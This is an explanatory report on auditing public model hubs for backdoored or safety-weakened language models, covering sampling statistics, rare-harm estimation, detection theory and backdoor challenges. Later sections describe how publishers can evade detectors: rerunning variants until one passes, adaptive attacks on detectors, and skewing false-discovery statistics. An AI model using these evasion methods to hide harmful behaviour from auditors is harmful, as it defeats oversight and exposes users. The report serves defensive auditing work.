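The deep audit should also use new prompts. The auditor chose the 61 models because they did badly on the old prompts, and some of the harmless models did badly only by chance. Reusing those answers would count the same chance results against them twice.

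### Why some models should be chosen at random

The auditor cannot tell from this programme how many of the 9,000 models dropped at the first stage are harmful. If the programme finds four harmful models next year instead of 11, the auditor cannot tell whether there are fewer harmful models or publishers have learned to avoid the signals.

Updating the ranking can make this worse. If auditors mainly test models with suspicious names, most of the harmful models they find will have suspicious names, and they may conclude that names should get even more weight.

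The solution is to draw a random sample from the 9,000 and test it as if the models had passed the first stage. With 500 models, the short tests would cost $1,500. About 25 harmless models would go on to a deep audit, at a cost of $2,500. The sample would add $4,000, or 28 per cent of the new total of $14,100.

A sample of this size can reveal a serious failure of the ranking but not a small one. If 180 of the 9,000 models were harmful, the sample would contain about ten of them, and the tests would confirm about seven. If only five were harmful, the sample would probably contain none. If the tests found nothing, the auditor could say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 75 of the 9,000 are harmful. That limit allows for the 28 per cent of harmful models that the two tests would miss, but it does not cover kinds of harm that neither test can detect.

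There is some evidence that obscure models can be very different from popular ones. Kahana and colleagues tested more than 2,000 fine-tunes and found rarely downloaded models that clearly outperformed the popular choices. One Llama derivative solved 96.0 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, while the popular version solved 83.2 per cent. The best models did not cluster near the root of the family tree, and for more than 90 per cent of them, the documentation did not mention what they were good at. The researchers were looking for good models, but harmful ones could be just as hard to predict from popularity or ancestry.

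Epidemiologists similarly distinguish tests that identify infected people from surveillance that estimates how common an infection is (Aldridge and Ellis, 2021, *Pooled testing and its applications in the COVID-19 pandemic*). Britain used a random survey of its population for surveillance. An auditor's random sample is also surveillance, so the auditor should judge it by how well it measures the ranking's failures, not by how many harmful models it finds.

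A random sample is hard to game if the auditor draws it after the models are uploaded, because an attacker cannot lower a model's chance of selection by changing its name, model card or download count.

### Could one test cover many models?

Group testing could save far more money than a better ranking, if it worked for AI models. The economist Robert Dorfman proposed it in 1943 as a way to test American army recruits for syphilis. A laboratory mixes blood samples from several people and tests the mixture. A negative result clears everyone in the group, and after a positive result the laboratory tests each person separately.

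With a perfect test, a group of s people needs one test if nobody is infected and s + 1 tests otherwise. If p is the prevalence, the average number of tests per person is

1/s + 1 − (1 − p)ˢ.

At a prevalence of 0.2 per cent, testing in groups of 23 takes 0.043 group tests and 0.045 individual tests per person, or about 9 per cent as many tests as testing everyone individually. For 10,000 people, the laboratory would run 435 group tests. About 20 would be positive, leading to about 450 individual tests and a total of about 885.

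For a prevalence p, Aldridge and Ellis give the best group size as about 1/√p, which is 22 here, and the number of tests per person as about 2√p. The saving shrinks as the condition becomes more common. According to *Nested Group Testing Procedures for Screening* (2021), at a prevalence of 1 per cent the best group size is 11 and the laboratory needs about 20 per cent as many tests as it would for individual testing. Dorfman's method saves nothing above a prevalence of about 30 per cent, so it could suit rare backdoors but might be useless for weakened safeguards, which affected 61 per cent of the variants in Cao and colleagues' experiments.

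With imperfect tests, Dorfman's method would miss more infected people than individual testing but raise fewer false alarms. At 90 per cent sensitivity, it would find only 81 per cent of infected people, because each must test positive twice. At a 1 per cent false positive rate, it would produce about five false alarms among 10,000 people, compared with about 100 from individual testing.

All of this depends on mixing the samples, and no published study appears to show that auditors can do this with AI models. Averaging the weights of 23 derivatives of the same base would leave each derivative's changes at only 1/23 of their original strength, which might be too weak to set off a backdoor. Adding the changes at full strength would avoid this, but they could interfere with one another and produce a model that behaves like none of the 23. In either case, a harmless merged model would not prove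 that all 23 were harmless.

Pooling blood samples also dilutes them, but laboratories can measure how much this reduces a test's sensitivity. Researchers could do the same for models by merging one backdoored adapter with different numbers of clean ones and recording how often the trigger still activates the backdoor. They would also need to check whether merging clean adapters creates harmful behaviour that none of them had on its own.

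A more modest kind of pooling may already be possible. An auditor could send a prompt to 23 models separately, give the judge all 23 answers at once, and have it check them individually only if it finds something harmful in the batch. This would reduce the number of calls to the judge, but the auditor would still have to run all 23 models, and the judge might miss one harmful answer among 22 harmless ones.

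## How many harmful models will be missed, especially if attackers adapt?

An auditor can put an upper limit on the number of missed models only for harms that the tests can detect. A publisher who knows the tests can try to create harms that the tests miss. A test of ordinary length can also miss a harm that nobody tried to hide, if that harm appears too rarely.

### Behaviour that rarely appears

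If a harmful behaviour appears in a share r of a model's answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random prompts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

| How often the behaviour appears | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 prompts | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 3,000,000 |

Such rare behaviour matters if many people use the model. A model that receives a million queries a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query, would produce one harmful answer a day on average (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*).

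They also asked five safety-trained models the same 313 harmful questions repeatedly. When a Llama model with eight billion weights gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6 per cent of the questions harmfully. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each question, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent of them. For Olmo, another open-weight model, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. These results depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. Even if every answer were harmless, a judge that mislabelled one in 10,000 would wrongly find a harmful answer to about 63 per cent of the questions.

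To avoid sampling 10,000 answers, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model, sample from that, and correct for the difference. Each harmful answer counts as

(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the unsafe version).

Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 1,000 times as likely to come from that version as from the original. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original is then 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It needs the model's weights, and it covers only the questions the auditor asks. Harmless-looking changes in wording sometimes changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

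### Extrapolating to prompts nobody has tried

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of test prompts to predict how likely the worst of many more future prompts is to draw a harmful behaviour. They estimate this chance for each test prompt. Let Q(n) be the level that the chance reaches or exceeds for only one prompt in n. They found that −ln Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

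Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 0.01 per cent chance of drawing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.1 per cent chance. The values of −ln Q are 9.2 and 6.9, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln Q by 0.75. Applying this factor twice more gives 5.2 and 3.9, so the riskiest prompt in 10,000 should have a chance of about 0.6 per cent, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 2 per cent.

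Jones and colleagues fitted this trend to the ten riskiest prompts in tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, then predicted how risky the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000 that asked for dangerous chemical or biological instructions. Their forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method.

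The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same population as the test prompts. This assumption may be reasonable for weakened safeguards if the auditor tests with realistic requests, but it fails for a backdoor.

*Example: A particular serial number sets off a model's backdoor. None of the auditor's 1,000 prompts contains it, so the forecast describes the model as if it had no backdoor.*

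Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a problem closer to searching for a trigger. They fed random text to very small language models and estimated how often each model would choose a particular next word. They used about 4.3 billion trials to measure the true rates, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but let each estimation method run the model only 65,536 times.

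One approach searches for inputs that produce the word, then corrects its estimate for having searched. Another records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and estimates how often that activity would reach a state that produces the word. One version of the second approach splits each record into two parts and recombines the parts as if they were independent, which turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

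Both approaches beat plain sampling, and searching did best. But if a search finds no input that produces the word, its estimate is zero, and this is likely to happen when an auditor is looking for an unknown trigger. Wu and Hilton give the extreme case of a model that calculates a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hashes as random.

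Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested these methods and judged searching less favourably. The search estimates often fell to zero for the rarest words. Wu and Hilton had used the true rates to adjust every method's estimates before scoring them, which an auditor could not do. The recombining method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest words.

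Parulekar and Liu propose a third method, which breaks a rare event into a chain of common ones. For example, thirty steps that each have a probability of one half have a combined probability of about one in a billion. This method was less biased than recombining, although its estimates were sometimes much too low. The recombining method scored better when underestimates were treated as far worse than overestimates, as they may be in a search for dangerous models.

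None of this work is ready for screening a hub. The models had at most four layers, the inputs were random, and the "behaviour" was a single word. A random three-word string from a vocabulary of 50,000 words matches a given trigger one time in 125 trillion, which is 125,000 times rarer than the rarest event in the experiments.

### Harmful models among those that passed

Suppose an auditor picks n models at random from those that the programme did not flag, gives each a deep audit and finds nothing harmful. If the audit has sensitivity S, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of harmful models is

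[1 − 0.05^(1/n)] / S.

With 300 models and a sensitivity of 90 per cent, the limit is 1.1 per cent, or 110 harmful models per 10,000 unflagged models. The table gives the limit per 10,000 for other values.

| Sensitivity of the deep audit | 300 models audited | 3,000 models audited |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 110 | 11 |
| 50% | 199 | 20 |
| 10% | 994 | 100 |
| 0% | No limit | No limit |

At $100 per audit, the price assumed earlier, the larger sample would cost $300,000. If the auditor found one harmful model among the 300, the limit at 90 per cent sensitivity would rise from 110 to about 175.

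The false non-discovery rate is the expected share of harmful models among those not flagged. It is the counterpart of the false discovery rate, and it can make a poor programme look good when harm is rare. The three-stage programme described earlier missed nine of 20 harmful models, or 45 per cent, but those nine were only 0.09 per cent of the nearly 10,000 unflagged models. If the programme had flagged nothing, the share would still have been only 0.2 per cent. When harm is rare, an auditor should report the estimated number of missed models as well as the rate.

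The hardest number to establish is the sensitivity. An auditor can measure it on planted harms, but real attackers may use other kinds. If w is the share of harmful models whose harm is of a known kind, then

overall sensitivity = w × (sensitivity to known kinds) + (1 − w) × (sensitivity to unknown kinds).

Suppose the audit finds 90 per cent of planted harms, but half of the real harmful models have a kind of harm it cannot detect. Its overall sensitivity is then 45 per cent, and the limit of 110 should have been 221. Planting more of the known harms would make the 90 per cent figure more precise but would provide no information about w or the unknown kinds. Similarly, tests on malicious pickle files could not have shown that scanners would miss the harmful chat templates that the Malspark scan found.

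One partial check is to leave an entire kind of harm out of the detectors' development, then test them on it. This measures how well they detect an unfamiliar kind of harm, but only one that someone on the auditor's side had already thought of.

### What theory rules out

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, ask whether any detector could work against every backdoor. In their setting, an attacker may replace part of the training data with poisoned examples before someone trains the model as usual. The attacker may choose any poisoned examples that, as a group, differ substantially from clean ones. The detector gets the trained model and some clean examples, and must decide whether the attacker poisoned the training data.

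They prove that if the number of possible training examples is infinite, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than random guessing. This holds even if the detector can also see the training data and knows the exact distribution of clean examples.

If the number of possible examples is finite, detection needs a training set of at least roughly

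√[β × (number of possible examples) × ln(1/(2α))],

where α is the acceptable error rate and β sets how much the clean and poisoned examples may overlap. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible values. With an α of 5 per cent and a β of one half, the training set would need about 10¹¹⁸ images.

The square root arises for the same reason as in the birthday problem. An attacker could draw the poisoned examples evenly from a secretly chosen half of all possible images. Until an image repeats, the sample can't be distinguished from one drawn from the whole set, and repeats are unlikely until the sample size is about the square root of the number of possible images.

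The theorem is about the worst case. Pichler and colleagues stress that it does not rule out detecting particular kinds of backdoor, and they conclude that detectors must make assumptions about the attacker. Under its definition, any poisoned training set is a backdoor, whether or not the model learned anything harmful from it, so an auditor who cares only about models that do harm may have an easier task.

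Cryptographers have studied attackers who construct a model's weights directly. According to Khilar's review of this work, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, in two types of simple two-layer network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient auditor can detect, even with access to all the weights. "Efficient" excludes methods that would take impossibly long, and the proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Later papers extended these results to image-recognition networks and, for one class of deep networks, to auditors with unlimited computing power. None of these proofs concerns a large language model.

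Khilar also cites a reply by the researcher Kaneko, which applies to attackers who can only fine-tune a model on poisoned data. The model then has to learn to recognise the trigger from examples through ordinary training. Kaneko argues that this training cannot install a trigger that is too hard for the model to learn, and that an auditor with the weights can reconstruct a trigger that the model can learn.

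If Kaneko is right, the chance of detecting a backdoor depends heavily on where the attacker works. A customer of a fine-tuning service can usually supply only training examples, so the provider's auditor has a reasonable chance of finding a backdoor. A publisher on a public hub uploads the weights and can edit them by any method, so the argument that poisoned models are easier to detect is little help to the hub's auditor. However, many attackers may not bother with anything more difficult than fine-tuning.

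### Two public challenges

In July 2026 the security company Vulcora challenged the public to find a backdoor it had built into a small model. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* describes seven models made from the same base, SmolLM2, with 135 million weights. One was a demonstration that revealed its hidden behaviour when given a published prompt. Five were decoys, and the last had a secret trigger sentence. The prize for recovering that sentence doubled daily until it reached $51,200.

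Vulcora had first tried a range of published detectors. All those that could run on a language model missed the backdoor, and a couple gave a clean model a higher suspicion score than the backdoored one. The company says this is because detectors rely on statistical traces of training, which this backdoor lacks. When the contest closed, Vulcora announced that the backdoored model had been the "least" suspicious of the seven. That ranking matters more for screening than whether anyone recovered the sentence, because an auditor checking the most suspicious models first would have reached the backdoored one last.

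But this is only one backdoor, and a detector that ranked the seven models at random would put it last one time in seven. Vulcora also built the backdoor and chose the detectors. The result supports the theoretical warning about hand-built weights, but it cannot show how often detectors fail against them.

According to the model card for Vulcora's *protora-mbd-challenge-2*, contestants should load the model at full precision because lower precision breaks the backdoor. An auditor who lowered the precision of every model to save memory would therefore be testing a harmless copy. Auditors should run each model at the precision its users will use.

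Jane Street, a trading firm, had launched a similar challenge in February with three very large models and a smaller warm-up model. Contestants could send prompts and see some of the models' internal activity. According to the firm, as relayed in tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the warm-up and three fully solved the first large model, but nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two.

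The warm-up was easier than the firm had intended, because its trigger was the first 15 digits of pi but general mentions of pi often worked too. The first large model's trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid, which few people would try by chance. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes another contestant's attempt, in which prompting failed but examining the weights solved some of the models.

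The challenge also produced convincing false alarms. tushard found that one large model wrote an insecure password check when its instructions began with the line "Current year: 2025." and a secure one when the year was 2026. The effect was repeatable and looked much like a backdoor, but it was not the one Jane Street had planted. Contestants knew that every model had a backdoor, but an auditor who found such an effect in an ordinary derivative model would have to decide whether anyone had put it there.

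### Publishers who know the tests

Attackers can defeat a detector if they know how it works. Khilar's token-ranking method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, so Khilar then tried to defeat it. Under one type of attack, the method failed on all 16 models, although the attack also broke the backdoor in four of them. Under another, designed around the detector's formula, the method failed on both models at every setting tried, while the backdoor kept working every time and the models' normal accuracy did not change.

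An attacker can evade a public detector without understanding it, by running it on many variants of a backdoored model and uploading only one that passes. Suppose the detector finds 90 per cent of backdoored models, and each variant has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing. The attacker will need ten attempts on average to get a variant that passes, and 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one. The detector will miss every model this attacker uploads, although its published sensitivity is still 90 per cent.

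Attackers can also interfere with the statistics. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (Chen, Szechtman and Seri, 2025) proves that altering a few test results, sometimes only one, can break the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure's limit on false discoveries. The limit depends on harmless models' results being random, which they no longer are once an attacker deliberately alters them.

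In the attack Chen and colleagues analyse, altering c results raises the FDR by about c/k, where k is the length of the resulting list. If the list would normally have 22 models, one altered result can add about 4 percentage points and five can add up to about 19. On a list of 1,000, five would add only half a point. Short lists are the most vulnerable, so rare harms such as backdoors are again difficult. The analysis assumes an attacker who sees every result and knows which models are harmless, but Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker without this knowledge would do nearly as well when most models are harmless.

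This attack creates false alarms, which can indirectly cause misses because each one uses up a deep audit that could have gone to another model. An attacker could also hide harmful models by slipping similar ones into the clean reference set.

### Secret tests, random audits and varied detectors

Keeping tests secret stops attackers from rehearsing against them. In a small example by Pichler and colleagues, an attacker replaced about half of 150 training examples without changing the one summary of the data that the detector checked. The detector's p-value was 0.24, so it raised no alarm. The attacker had to know which summary to preserve, so a detector using a secretly chosen summary could have caught the change. The theorem still applies to secret tests, though, because it also covers detectors that make random choices.

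Each published verdict also leaks information about a secret test. If a hub labels each upload within minutes, an attacker can upload variants from several accounts until one gets a clean label. Delaying the labels, releasing them in batches and changing the prompts regularly would slow the attacker down. Prompts are easier to change than detectors, so an auditor could publish the method and its error rates but keep the prompts secret.

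Honest publishers cannot challenge a test that is kept secret. Vulcora dealt with a similar problem by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the answer before its contest, then revealing the answer afterwards. An auditor could do the same with a set of prompts, so that anyone could later confirm that the auditor had not changed them to get a particular result.

A publisher cannot avoid a random audit by making a model look ordinary. Suppose an auditor deeply audits a random 5 per cent of models each month, and the audit detects 90 per cent of the harmful models it examines. A harmful model then has a 4.5 per cent chance of being found in a given month and a 42 per cent chance of being found within a year. If the audit cannot detect that model's kind of harm, the chance is zero however often the auditor repeats it.

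Random audits may also deter attackers, but only if attackers lose something when caught. At a 4.5 per cent chance of discovery, an attack stops being worthwhile when the penalty is more than about 21 times the gain. A company with a verified contract and a reputation could face such a penalty, but someone who can open a new hub account in a minute loses almost nothing.

An attacker facing varied detectors must evade several tests at once. Three detectors that each find 60 per cent of harmful models would together find 94 per cent if their misses were independent, but still only 60 per cent if they all missed the same models. The best combinations therefore use different kinds of evidence, such as weights, answers and training data. There is some sign that this makes evasion harder. Khilar observes that attacks that disguise a model's internal activity tend to damage its abilities, while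 attacks that only restrict which weights change do almost no damage.

The auditor should also avoid using the suspect model to choose which weights a detector examines. Khilar tried three rules that chose weights according to how much they had changed, and low-effort attacks defeated all three. A fixed choice withstood more of the attacks, though not the two most effective ones. In the eight models trained to evade the detector's formula, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places examined and was hidden only in the combined score. A second detector that combined the evidence differently might have found it.

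Each extra detector adds false alarms. If each of the three wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless models, and their errors are independent, together they would flag about 300 of 10,000 harmless models, compared with 100 for one detector. An auditor who can do only 100 deep audits would then have to raise every detector's threshold, and would lose some of the sensitivity the extra detectors were meant to provide.
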